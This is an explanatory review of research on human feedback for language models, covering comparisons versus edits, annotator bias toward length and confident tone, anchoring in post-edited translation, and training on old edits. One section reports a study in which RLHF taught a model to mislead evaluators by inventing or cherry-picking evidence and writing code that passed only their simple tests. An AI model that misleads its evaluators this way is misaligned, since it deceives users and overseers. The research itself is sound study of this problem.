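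Crowd workers (377 of them) made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 "experts", all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, made another 200. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which chess also uses. The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. An answer rated 100 points higher than another should win 64% of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

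| Answer | Length in words | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 100 | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three minor factual errors | 100 | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major factual errors | 100 | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 100 | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct | 50 | 970 | 1029 |
| About three major factual errors | 50 | 937 | 832 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from the crowd workers by 121 points, while adding three major factual errors lowered it by only 66. By these ratings, they would prefer a long answer with three major errors to a short correct one 58% of the time. They also penalized grammatical mistakes slightly more than major factual errors, presumably because they could spot bad grammar without checking anything.

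The experts did much better. They would choose the short correct answer over the long wrong one 69% of the time, and they minded major errors far more than bad grammar. But they also liked length. Shortening a correct answer lowered its rating by 133 points, while one minor error lowered it by only 25. Their ratings are less certain because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

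Effort may explain part of the difference. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowd workers had to wait only 20 seconds before submitting an answer. Wu and Aji conclude that people generally don't check facts unless an error is glaring. A longer answer can be more useful, but people seem to give credit for detail without checking whether it is true.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly found that people who assessed chatbot answers over three rounds treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. They sometimes missed factual errors amid the detail.

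### Why a confident tone hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied tone. Annotators saw two outputs at a time but gave each one an overall rating from 1 to 5, so this was not strictly a comparison. A different group marked whether each output contained particular kinds of error. The researchers estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and contradictions between the output and the request lowered it much less.

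This may be because people who gave overall ratings missed the factual errors, or because they saw them and didn't care much. The next experiment supports the first explanation, at least in part. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models write in either a cautious or an authoritative tone. They also carefully checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate how many errors the outputs contained.

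The annotators found too few factual errors overall, and the shortfall was largest in the authoritative outputs. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in the normal ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to assert less, so they contained less that could be wrong.

These people had explicit instructions to look for factual errors, so the bias affects error labels as well as overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues also found that annotators reported more factual errors in an output when it answered a different question from the one displayed, even though the mismatch did not make its facts any less true. People probably form a general impression first, which then affects how many errors they see. The researchers' own checks are imperfect because they knew what effect they were looking for, but their result does not depend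 on people's ratings of overall quality.

Even a comparer who isn't swayed by tone or length can't record an error that both responses share, like the missing alcohol warning in the pharmacy example.

### When training makes errors more convincing

A model trained to win approval may also learn to make more of the errors that people miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long passages, where the model had to choose one of two answers and argue for it. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the responses of two models. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well with the reward model.

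People approved of the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. The model had learned to select convenient evidence or invent it, and to argue consistently for a false conclusion.

The people in this experiment judged one answer at a time and had three minutes to check it against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. They would no doubt have caught more errors with more time. But three minutes is longer than annotators often spend on a comparison, and these people had a reason to try because correct decisions paid twice as much as wrong ones.

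Training on judgements of single answers can also lead people to accept more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reward model trained on such judgements, made without time limits. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, about as much as in the original experiment. In a programming task, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. Acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests.

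Whether edits would avoid the problem depends on how we train on them. A model trained to imitate edited responses learns the errors that editors missed, but isn't rewarded for making new ones. Reinforcement learning to minimize edit distance does reward new errors that editors miss, because it penalizes only the changes they make. An editor who leaves a persuasive falsehood unchanged therefore reinforces it, as does someone who chooses a response containing it in a comparison.

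### How to test editors against comparers

None of the studies discussed here gave the same planted errors to people who edited and people who compared. The 44% for translators in QE4PE and the ratings in *Style Over Substance* come from different tasks, with different errors and very different people. They also measure different things, because someone comparing responses can pick the better one by luck without noticing any errors.

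We can correct for luck if we make a simple assumption. Suppose that a person notices the error with probability $d$ and then picks the correct response, but otherwise chooses at random. The probability that she picks the correct response is

$$d + \frac{1-d}{2} = \frac{1+d}{2}$$

An editor who catches 44% of errors therefore notices as many as a comparer who picks the correct response 72% of the time. A comparer who is right 60% of the time has noticed just 20% of the errors, although 60% sounds only moderately worse than 72%.

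The ratings of Wu and Aji's long answers imply that crowd workers would prefer the correct answer to the one with three major errors 59% of the time, and experts 83% of the time. The formula converts these to detection rates of 19% and 65%. These estimates are very rough because the two answers also differed in other ways, people only had to notice one of the three errors, and some may have noticed an error but preferred that answer anyway. We therefore can't conclude from 65% and 44% that comparison beats editing.

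A proper experiment could start with several hundred responses that contain one planted error each. The errors should include wrong numbers, invented facts, missing warnings and removed negations, since editors clearly don't catch all kinds equally well. Each participant would work on some responses as an editor and on others as a comparer, in random order, and would never see the same response twice. The comparisons should be of three kinds:

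- the flawed response against an otherwise identical one without the error
- the flawed response against a correct one that is shorter and less confident
- the flawed response against another response with the same error

Pairs of responses that differ only by an error in one of them would show how well people can recognise it, but they would make the task unrealistically easy because people can find the error by looking for the difference. Pairs in which the correct response is shorter would show how well people still recognise the error when length and tone favour the wrong choice. If both responses contain the same error, people's choices can't show whether they noticed it, so the researchers would have to ask them afterwards what was wrong with each response.

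The researchers should count the errors that editors missed separately from those they noticed but failed to fix. They should also include some responses without planted errors, to see how often editors damage good text and how often comparers imagine a fault. Finally, they need to record how long each task takes. If editing catches twice as many errors but takes five times as long, a developer might do better with more comparisons, at least for errors that appear in only one of the two responses.

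The experiment would need only about 150 independent attempts in each condition to distinguish a detection rate of 44% from one of 60%, by the usual statistical standards. Each condition in QE4PE had 78 attempts from six people. Attempts by the same person are not independent, so a good study would need more people as well as more errors.

### Highlights and critiques as help for reviewers

Highlights can help people who miss errors because they don't know where to look, but the results in QE4PE are less impressive than the overall gain suggests. Translators who saw the unsupervised highlights corrected only 60% of the planted errors, although the highlights covered all 13 in both languages.

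One reason is that the software also highlighted a lot of other text. The unsupervised highlights covered 16–20% of the text, and translators changed only a fifth to a quarter of what was highlighted. One translator called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". It is reasonable to ignore most highlights under those conditions, but people will inevitably ignore some correct ones too.

A highlight in the wrong place can also make people less careful elsewhere. All six translators without highlights corrected an error that the researchers had added to the draft. The supervised highlights did not cover this error in either language, and only three of the six translators who saw those highlights corrected it. This is only one error and a few translators, but the Dutch edits show a similar pattern. Translators who saw the oracle highlights were 4.3 times as likely to change highlighted text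 as other text. For translators who had not seen them, Sarti and colleagues calculated a ratio of only 2.6 using the same highlights.

The count of all major errors is even less clear. The table shows how many remained in the 148 segments, averaged over the three translators in each condition.

| | Draft | No highlights | Oracle | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 55 | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
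| Dutch | 39 | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |

Oracle highlights had the best result in Italian and the worst in Dutch, while unsupervised highlights had the best result in Dutch and the worst in Italian. There is no obvious reason why these uncertainty highlights should help Dutch translators and harm Italian ones this much. More likely, some translators, or some of the people who counted the errors, were stricter than others. The planted errors are better evidence because everyone agrees that they are errors, and all three kinds of highlights helped with them.

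Another limitation of the oracle highlights is that they covered only about two thirds of the planted errors, because they were based on what earlier editors had changed. If most editors miss an error, highlights based on their edits won't mark it. An error detector trained on past edits would have the same problem.

Like marks, highlights can't show that something is missing, such as the alcohol warning. A written critique could identify the omission. It could also explain why a passage is wrong, so that the reviewer can check the reason instead of guessing why the software highlighted the passage.

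None of the experiments above measured whether critiques help people catch planted errors, so the evidence is indirect. The editors for HelpSteer3 had written criticism and often ignored it, which suggests that a critique needs to be specific enough to verify quickly. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the critique also matters. Their model editor, working from automatic error feedback, removed 28% of the major errors in human translations, while human editors had barely reduced them. But it added errors to GPT-4's version. A critic may be most useful when its blind spots differ from those of both the writer and the reviewer.

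Critiques can also be wrong, and a convincing wrong critique could do more harm than a misplaced highlight. The wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment misled even experienced radiologists, and Wen and colleagues' model became good at arguing for false answers. Tests of critiques should therefore include some that object to correct statements and count how often people then introduce an error or reject the better response.

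For comparisons, the easiest remedy is to ask about specific qualities instead of an overall winner. Wu and Aji had people and GPT-4 judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 noticeably better at judging accuracy, but it didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' judgements. Asking about accuracy doesn't give people the facts they need to judge it. Highlights or critiques might provide those facts if they direct the comparer to a claim and to a source that confirms or refutes it.

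A critique could even reveal an error that both responses share. To report it, the annotator would need a checkbox for "neither is safe to use" or permission to edit the response she picks.

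## How the draft shapes edits collected in real use

Editors keep the wording in a draft that is fine, along with any errors they overlook. The edited version is therefore likely to be closer to the draft than what the editor would have written from scratch. Researchers call this effect anchoring. It matters to developers because many of them have large collections of people's edits to the outputs of models they have since replaced.

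Planted errors can't fully measure anchoring, because anchoring can also leave sound phrases from the draft in the text. Researchers look for it by comparing edited texts with texts that other people produced from the same source without seeing a draft.

### Traces of the draft in finished translations

Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, made this comparison for three collections of translated news and subtitles. The title is a name for the features that set edited machine translations apart from translations made from scratch. He looked for them with four measures:

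- Variety of vocabulary is the number of different words divided by the total number. "Take two tablets a day, two tablets only" has six different words out of eight, or 0.75.
- Density is the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among all the words.
- The length measure is the difference in characters between source and translation, divided by the length of the source.
- For word order, a program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Toral then calculated how much better typical sequences from the target language predict these labels than typical sequences from the source language do. A low score means that the translation follows the source language's word order.

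The table shows how edited texts and raw machine translations differed from translations made from scratch, as ranges over six comparisons.

| Measure | Edited texts | Raw machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | 1.2–4.8% lower | 2.9–10.9% lower |
| Density | 0.5–4.3% lower | 0.7–5.1% lower |
| Difference in length from the source | 38.5% lower to 6.7% higher | 9.1–38.5% lower |
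| Word-order score | 2.0–13.8% lower | 3.1–33.7% lower |

The vocabulary results fit anchoring best. Machine translations always had the least varied vocabulary and translations from scratch the most varied, with edited texts in between. In the five comparisons where the raw translations came from the same systems as the drafts, editors closed between 30% and 81% of the gap in variety between machine translations and translations from scratch. The density results fit less well, because in three of the six comparisons edited texts were even less dense than the machine translations, which anchoring can't explain.

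The collections also have weaknesses. In one, the people translating from scratch worked from Czech originals, while the machines worked from English, German or Spanish versions. In another, professionals did the editing, but volunteers did the translations from scratch. The editors of both collections were also told to edit only lightly and so stay close to the draft. The fairest comparison is the third, where professionals fully edited English translations of Chinese news. The edited versions had 4.8% less variety and a 3.3% lower word-order score than translations from scratch.

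Less varied text isn't always worse. Toral concedes that technical texts need consistency, and a medicine leaflet that switches between "tablets" and "pills" might confuse a patient. In one study he reviews, 63% of readers preferred the version of a software manual translated from scratch, although readers had rated the edited one as more accurate. In another, Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada read texts about library services, and 49% preferred an edited version while 42% preferred one translated from scratch.

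Farrell's *Current evidence of post-editese* shows anchoring in the translation of a single phrase. Italian students translated one short Wikipedia text from scratch and edited a machine translation of another. One of the texts contained "there are" four times, which the machine translated as "ci sono" three times and "vi sono" once, both correct. Students translating from scratch chose some other solution 43% of the time. Students editing the machine translation did so only 11% of the time, although they had not been told to keep as much of the draft as they could.

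Counting "ci sono" was enough to tell edited texts from the others in about three cases out of four. The same method had worked every time in an earlier test, but with only six translators and a different translation system. Farrell concludes that the effect is weakening as machine translations become more varied.

Giving comparable people different drafts of the same text is an even better test. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, had GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asked for varied vocabulary and natural French structures. They randomly gave each of 12 students one draft to edit. The second draft's vocabulary was 5.6% more varied than the first's, and after editing the gap was still 5.5%.

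But editing removed most of the difference in sentence structure between the two drafts. By the researchers' most thorough measure, the free draft departed from the English structure 13% more than the literal one before editing and 3% more afterward, because students made the literal draft freer and the free draft slightly more literal. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but with six students per draft, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students who had the free draft also seemed to edit less and leave more errors, which is consistent with the earlier results on fluent translations.

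### When edited text becomes the yardstick

If editors keep a system's wording, measuring systems by how closely their output matches the edited text gives that system an unfair advantage. This happened in 2020 at WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. The organisers had told the agencies producing the reference translations not to use machine translation. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel became suspicious when an online system matched the Czech reference better than the system that people had rated best (*Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, 2021). The agency that produced the reference later admitted that it had edited the online system's output.

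Kloudová and colleagues commissioned two independent translations and compared the scores. The first three rows of the table show BLEU, which measures overlap on a 100-point scale.

| | System behind the draft | Best-rated system |
|---|---|---|
| Against the edited reference | 41.1 | 35.9 |
| Against the first independent translation | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| Against the second independent translation | 26.4 | 30.2 |
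| Human rating (0–10) | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The edited reference reversed the ranking of the two systems, even though it was a good translation, with a human rating of 8.2, higher than either system's. A text can therefore be good enough to publish but a poor standard for comparing models. The reference also kept some of the machine's mistakes. In one sentence, it treated "Taco Tuesday", the custom of eating tacos on Tuesdays, as the name of a restaurant.

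In *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation*, Popović, Arčan and Lommel (2016) found the same bias with four systems. Professional translators edited every system's drafts, and each system scored highest against the edits of its own drafts. When the reference was the edited drafts of the system that people ranked lowest, that system came first with a BLEU score of 35.4, while the system people ranked highest scored 21.2.

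One German sentence shows how this happens. One draft said a few cars were "off the road", and the editor left it unchanged. Another draft had an ungrammatical sentence about a car in a ditch, and the editor corrected the grammar but kept the ditch. Neither editor was careless, yet the results differ because the drafts did. Across the collection, turning one edited version into another took 34 to 43 edits per 100 words, while turning an edited version into the independent translation took about 70. The second figure is probably inflated, because this is one of the collections Toral also used, and its independent translators worked from Czech.

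Edited references are still useful. In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024), edited versions of human translations were usually better references than the originals. A system scored against an edit of its own draft loses points only where a person changed something, which is the idea behind HTER. This works well for tracking one system's progress, but to compare several systems fairly, people would have to edit the output of each one.

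Newer metrics that learn from human ratings may reduce the problem. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) replaced human references with error-free machine translations from unrelated systems, to approximate edited ones. BLEU then agreed with people on which of two systems was better in 65% of cases, down from 74%. COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, barely changed (69.3% to 68.5%). But because the references came from unrelated systems, the experiment doesn't show whether COMET also resists the stronger bias towards the system that wrote the draft.

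### Old edits and new models

Amazon's translation service has many edits of older systems' outputs, and collecting new ones for every new model would be very expensive. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, wanted to use the old edits to improve a newer 120-billion-parameter language model. They first measured how closely the edits resembled each system's output on 24,220 segments translated from English into Hindi.

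| Distance from the edited text | Old system's draft | New model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.426 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.379 | 0.500 |
| Share of segments where this was closer | 55.3% | 23.7% |

The edited text was equally far from both in the remaining 21%. Dhaipule and colleagues argue that the two distances would be about the same if the editors had worked independently of the draft, but that isn't necessarily true. Human translators and the old system might both use formal Hindi while the new model uses a more conversational style. Even translations made from scratch would then be closer to the old system's output.

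Closeness to the draft also does not show that the draft distorted the editor's judgement. Suppose the draft is "Take four tablets a day", the edited response is "Take two tablets a day, not with alcohol", and a newer model writes "Your daily dose is two tablets; avoid alcohol". The editor has fixed everything that was wrong, but her version is still closer to the draft than the newer model's is, because an edit keeps the sound parts. To measure anchoring, the researchers would need similar translators to translate the same segments without a draft. If those translations were on average 0.6 from the old system's output, the draft would have drawn the editors closer by about 0.17. If they were 0.43 from it, as the edits were, there would be no sign of anchoring.

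The sample is also selective. The researchers used a language model to pick out edits that made the Hindi more conversational or fixed the punctuation, so the figures exclude unchanged drafts and other kinds of edits.

Old edits can be worse than a new model's output even without anchoring in this strict sense. For example, a hospital might want doses written as figures. The old draft says "Take four tablets for each day", and an editor changes it to "Take 2 tablets for each day, not with alcohol". The new model writes "Take two tablets a day, and don't drink alcohol". The new model's sentence is better English, but only the edited one follows the hospital's rule. Dhaipule and colleagues call feedback stale when the edited response is better on a few qualities and worse on most others.

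SFT would teach the new model to write both "2" and "for each day". DPO widens the gap in likelihood between the edited response and the draft, but it doesn't control whether each becomes more or less likely. It might therefore make the edited sentence more likely, even though the new model already writes a better one.

### Learning from an edit without imitating it

The first part of the StalePO objective deals with this problem. With $y_w$ for the edited response and $y_l$ for the draft, training minimises

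$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \sigma\big(\tilde{r}(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\tilde{r}(y_w) - \tilde{r}(y_l)\big)$$

Apart from an addition explained below, $\tilde{r}$ is the implicit score from DPO, which is zero before training and falls when a response becomes less likely. The second term rewards a large gap between the scores of the edited response and the draft, as DPO does. The first term penalises a high score for the edited response. Suppose the edited response and the draft could end up with scores of 1 and −1, or of −1 and −3. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same. The StalePO loss is −0.15 in the first case and −0.61 in the second, so minimising it tends to make both old responses less likely, the draft more so, though it does not guarantee this.

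Making old responses less likely does not by itself tell the model what to write instead. The second part therefore protects $y_b$, a response that the new model wrote to the same request before training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}} = \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

If training halves the probability of the model's own response, this penalty is about 0.69. If the response becomes more likely, the penalty is zero. (Dhaipule and colleagues call this part an anchor, but it has nothing to do with the anchoring of editors.)

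The third part is the addition to the score:

$$\tilde{r}(y) = s(y) + \alpha\beta \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $s(y)$ is the DPO score, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word have moved from the original ones. The probability of a whole response can stay the same while one word becomes twice as likely and another half as likely, but the sum counts both changes. It also covers words that the response doesn't contain, so it can detect a model that has begun to concentrate probability on a few words.

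To test the result, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 5,000 Hindi segments on seven pass-or-fail checks, including style, accuracy and fluency. Professional translators judged 2,000 segments on the same qualities. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with the new model before this training.

| Training | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
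| SFT on the edits | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| First part only | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| First and second parts | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |
| StalePO, human judges | +13.8 | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 |

The old edits contained something useful that SFT and DPO failed to extract. Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary. Removing the second part left the model about where it started, but the first two alone achieved half the gain. They did not test the second and third parts without the first.

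The fall in accuracy is a real drawback. The trained model sometimes simplified too much, and the human judges found that most of the new accuracy errors were minor passages left untranslated. But a segment fails the combined test whether it has a clumsy phrase or a wrong dose, so a developer of medical software might not accept the drop in accuracy. Amazon also doesn't disclose the absolute pass rates, and a rise from 20% to 35% would mean something different from a rise from 80% to 95%.

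For Turkish, the researchers used about 10,000 edits without selecting them by type. StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2. Accuracy rose by a point, but no human judges checked these results.

The edited references again gave the wrong ranking. When the references were edits of the old system's Hindi translations, SFT raised BLEU from 37.4 to 45.8, while StalePO lowered it to 36.4. StalePO also had the lowest COMET score, so using a metric trained on human ratings did not correct the ranking here. A developer who relied on either metric would have rejected StalePO, which was the best model.

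StalePO is meant for edits that are better than the new model's output in some ways and worse in others. If they are worse in every way, the model can't learn anything useful from them. If they are better in every way, Dhaipule and colleagues recommend imitating them instead.

### What ordinary users' edits mean

Amazon's editors were following a company style guide, but people who use a writing assistant edit for their own purposes, and it is often impossible to tell from the text why they made a change. A pharmacist who deletes the alcohol warning from a patient's instructions may think it is wrong, may know that this patient doesn't drink, or may need to fit the text on a small label. Training a model on her edit as a general preference would be dangerous if she made it only to fit the label.

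A programmer may rewrite a model's function because it fails, because her team names variables differently, or because she has changed her mind about what the program should do. In that last case, the edit doesn't mean the model's first answer was wrong. In most chat tools, users can't edit a response directly, so they ask for a correction or start again. A request such as "make it shorter" at least gives a reason for the change, which an edit usually doesn't.

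Outputs that nobody edits are even harder to interpret. The output may be good, or the user may not have read it, or she may have given up on it and written the text herself. Some users copy the text into another program and correct it there, where the developer can't see the changes. In all these cases, the recorded edit distance is zero, which is the best possible score.

Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are good, and users leave 80% of the good ones and 50% of the flawed ones untouched. Then 71% of the untouched outputs are good, only a little more than the 60% of all outputs. Suppose the developer can also see which untouched outputs people went on to use, and that they used all of the good ones but only half of the flawed ones. Then 83% of the untouched outputs that people used are good. For untouched outputs, what people do with the text afterwards can therefore be better evidence of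 quality than the edit distance.

In DivEMT, by Sarti and colleagues, professional translators left only about 3% of Google's Ukrainian and Vietnamese drafts untouched, compared with a quarter of the Dutch and Italian ones. The difference may reflect the quality of the drafts, how readily those particular translators made changes, or both.

Some people leave a text unedited because it is too hard to fix. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study of 11 languages in which crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professionals did and edited them very little. The crowd workers tended to accept translations that were difficult to repair. A beginner who asks an AI for a program could likewise leave it unedited because they can't tell why it is wrong.

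In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human editors changed 52.2% of the segments in human translations. They were more likely to change literal translations, but the correlation was only 0.03, so we can infer almost nothing about how literal a segment was from the fact that they left it unchanged. Language models editing the same kind of drafts changed 87% to 99% of segments, so simulated users may be a poor guide to what real users leave alone.

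A developer who wants to learn from outputs that users left unedited should have reviewers check a random sample for errors. The reviewers would find out how many outputs contain errors, and whether users who spent longer on a text missed fewer errors. For edited outputs, asking a small share of users why they made a change would help separate corrections from personal taste and changes of plan.

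### Do old comparisons go stale too?

Dhaipule and colleagues believe that feedback becomes outdated whenever developers update models faster than they collect new preferences. They tested only edits, but old comparisons have a similar weakness. If a person preferred "Take two tablets a day" to "Take four tablets a day", and a new model always adds a warning about alcohol, the old winner is worse than what the new model writes. Training the new model on this pair with DPO might make the answer without the warning more likely.

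Old comparisons may even be less useful than old edits in one respect, because an editor can supply facts that the new model still gets wrong, such as the hospital's figures. But comparisons avoid the problem of a draft anchoring its editor, although the person comparing can choose only among the responses offered.

How quickly comparisons go stale also depends on how they are used. A reward model trained on the tablet example can learn that a correct dose matters, which remains true when a new model writes the responses. But if the new model never gets the dose wrong, learning this no longer helps improve it. Its remaining errors may be subtler ones that never decided comparisons between weaker models, and the reward model may score them badly because its training data had few examples of them.

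Developers could check whether the preferred responses in old comparisons are still worth imitating by showing people some of the old pairs again, with the new model's response as a third option. If people usually choose the new response, the old preferred responses are no longer worth imitating, though the rejected responses may still be useful as examples of what to avoid.

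## Training experiments with edited responses

Dhaipule and colleagues showed that a model can learn from old edits, but they had no comparisons to test the edits against. To learn which is better training material, researchers have to train one copy of a model on each and see which copy gives better answers. The most direct test so far is by CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. But their annotators only marked what was wrong, and the model wrote the edits.

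### People mark, the model rewrites

The researchers collected Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about them. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, generated two responses to each question. Four annotators read both responses, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list, such as factual error or wordiness. They then chose the better response. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per response.

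The model then rewrote its own response in steps, each dealing with one disliked passage. Suppose the response is "Take four tablets a day", and the annotator marks "four" as wrong and "a day" as incomplete. The model first writes "Take two tablets a day", then "Take two tablets a day, not with alcohol". This chain yields three kinds of training pair:

- A first edit pairs the second version with the original.
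- A full rewrite pairs the last version with the original.
- Stepwise edits pair each version with the one just before it.

The 277 chains had 1,303 steps in total. CH-Wang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on each kind of pair and another on 277 ordinary comparisons. People then judged 263 pairs of the resulting models' responses to 40 new questions, and the researchers turned the judgements into Elo ratings. GPT-4 judged a set of 2,898 pairs.

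| Training data | Elo, human judges | Difference from all stepwise edits (95% interval) | Elo, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Full rewrites, SFT only | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Comparisons | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edits | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
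| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | | 1629 |

By these ratings, people would prefer the model trained on all stepwise edits to the one trained on comparisons 73% of the time. The interval is wide, from 51% to 81%, so the human judgements alone barely establish an advantage. GPT-4's judgements show the advantage much more clearly. Neither the human nor the GPT-4 judgements show a reliable difference between stepwise edits and full rewrites.

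The annotators agreed moderately on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.47 on the 100 items that all four judged. Their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, so one annotator might well endorse another's marks. This is plausible, and it fits the Heidelberg result that a model can learn from marks that people disagree on. But the researchers did not ask the annotators to review each other's marks, so we don't know how many they would have endorsed.

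Marking added little time. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses, compared with 419 for only choosing the better one. The difference is surprisingly small, because an annotator would have had to highlight about ten passages and tick about 40 reasons in those 36 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues explain that choosing carefully between two long responses already requires finding their faults. If so, annotators who mark responses are mostly recording work they would do anyway. The figures would presumably differ for annotators who choose after a quick glance.

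The full procedure also yields about ten training pairs, while a comparison yields one. CH-Wang and colleagues describe this as more than nine times faster per pair. They warn against simply counting pairs, and their own results support the warning, since cutting the stepwise edits from 1,303 pairs to 277 lowered the human rating by only 14 points. In a footnote, they understate the method's benefit by crediting the 9% of extra time with raising the rating from 1612 to 1634. Training both of those models required the marks, and the model that required only comparisons scored 1465.

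### What the test leaves open

The experiment doesn't show how much the human marks contributed. The model that rewrote the responses could see the source document again, and it might have improved them without anyone telling it what was wrong. There was no control group of unguided rewrites to test this. CH-Wang and colleagues say they have not yet tried letting a model supply the marks.

All the edit-trained models also had an initial round of SFT on the full rewrites. The comparison-trained model did not, because a developer with only comparisons would have no rewrites. SFT alone barely changed the rating (1377 against 1383), so it may not explain the gap. But SFT can prepare a model for the next stage without visibly improving it, and developers who have only comparisons often do SFT on the preferred responses first, which would have made a fairer baseline here.

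The training losses also differed. The researchers tried four on each kind of data and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions, which was DPO for comparisons and a variant called APO-down for every kind of edit. Choosing losses this way is reasonable if the aim is to get the most out of each kind of data, but it means the results compare whole training recipes, not just kinds of data.

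Scale is another limitation. Developers normally train on many thousands of comparisons, and 277 may be too few when each gives so little information about the responses. The advantage of edits could shrink with more data or stronger models, and CH-Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether the method would improve frontier models.

Finally, the experiments measured success by comparisons. That makes the result more impressive in one way, since the comparison-trained model lost on the measure it had trained for. But the judges may have missed the same factual errors that people usually miss, and the ratings aren't adjusted for length. In a published example, the model replaced a sentence about nacho toppings with two longer ones. We can't tell from the ratings whether the edit-trained models were more accurate or only looked more thorough.

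### Training a translator on corrected drafts

In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) used edits written by people. Translation companies usually throw away the machine's draft once an editor has corrected it. Berger and colleagues argue that the draft is worth keeping because the two texts together form a preference that is reliable by construction, since the editor wrote the new version to improve on the old one. That is true of the editor's intention, but as we have seen, editors also change sentences that were fine and leave errors in ones they correct.

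The researchers also cite the 2018 Heidelberg study as evidence against comparisons, though ratings did clearly better there only among the most consistent annotators.

The data were 7,000 English sentences from Wikipedia with draft German translations, and 9,290 texts from Microsoft Office with draft Russian translations. Editors had changed almost all of the German drafts but left 57% of the Russian drafts unchanged. Tower-Base, the model being trained, had not written any of the drafts.

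For preference optimisation, the researchers used a relative of DPO called IPO. With $\Delta$ for the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between the edited response and the draft, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, while the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed gap, which is 5 for the value of $\beta$ used here. Berger and colleagues chose IPO because the edited version is preferred every time the model sees the pair, so DPO would keep widening the gap.

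The table shows quality on new texts as measured by XCOMET-XXL, an automatic metric on which higher is better. It also shows the gap in average log-probability per token between edited translations and drafts.

| Training | German quality | German gap | Russian quality | Russian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 0.049 | 65.1 | 0.161 |
| SFT | 97.0 | 0.073 | 93.6 | 0.133 |
| IPO | 97.2 | 0.134 | 72.9 | 0.217 |
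| SFT and IPO in one loss | 97.5 | 0.124 | 93.7 | 0.240 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.5 | 0.157 | 94.4 | 0.263 |
| SFT, then both in one loss | 97.6 | 0.150 | 94.8 | 0.419 |

SFT on the edited translations also made the faulty drafts more likely, although the model never saw the drafts during SFT. The two texts share most of their words, so training the model to produce one largely trains it to produce the other. For Russian, the drafts increased in likelihood even more than the edited translations, and the gap between them shrank.

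Preference optimisation widened the gap. In a 20-token German sentence, a gap of 0.073 per token makes the edited version about four times as likely as a draft of equal length, and a gap of 0.150 makes it about 20 times as likely. Even so, the best German model gave the draft a higher probability than the edited version in about 30% of test pairs.

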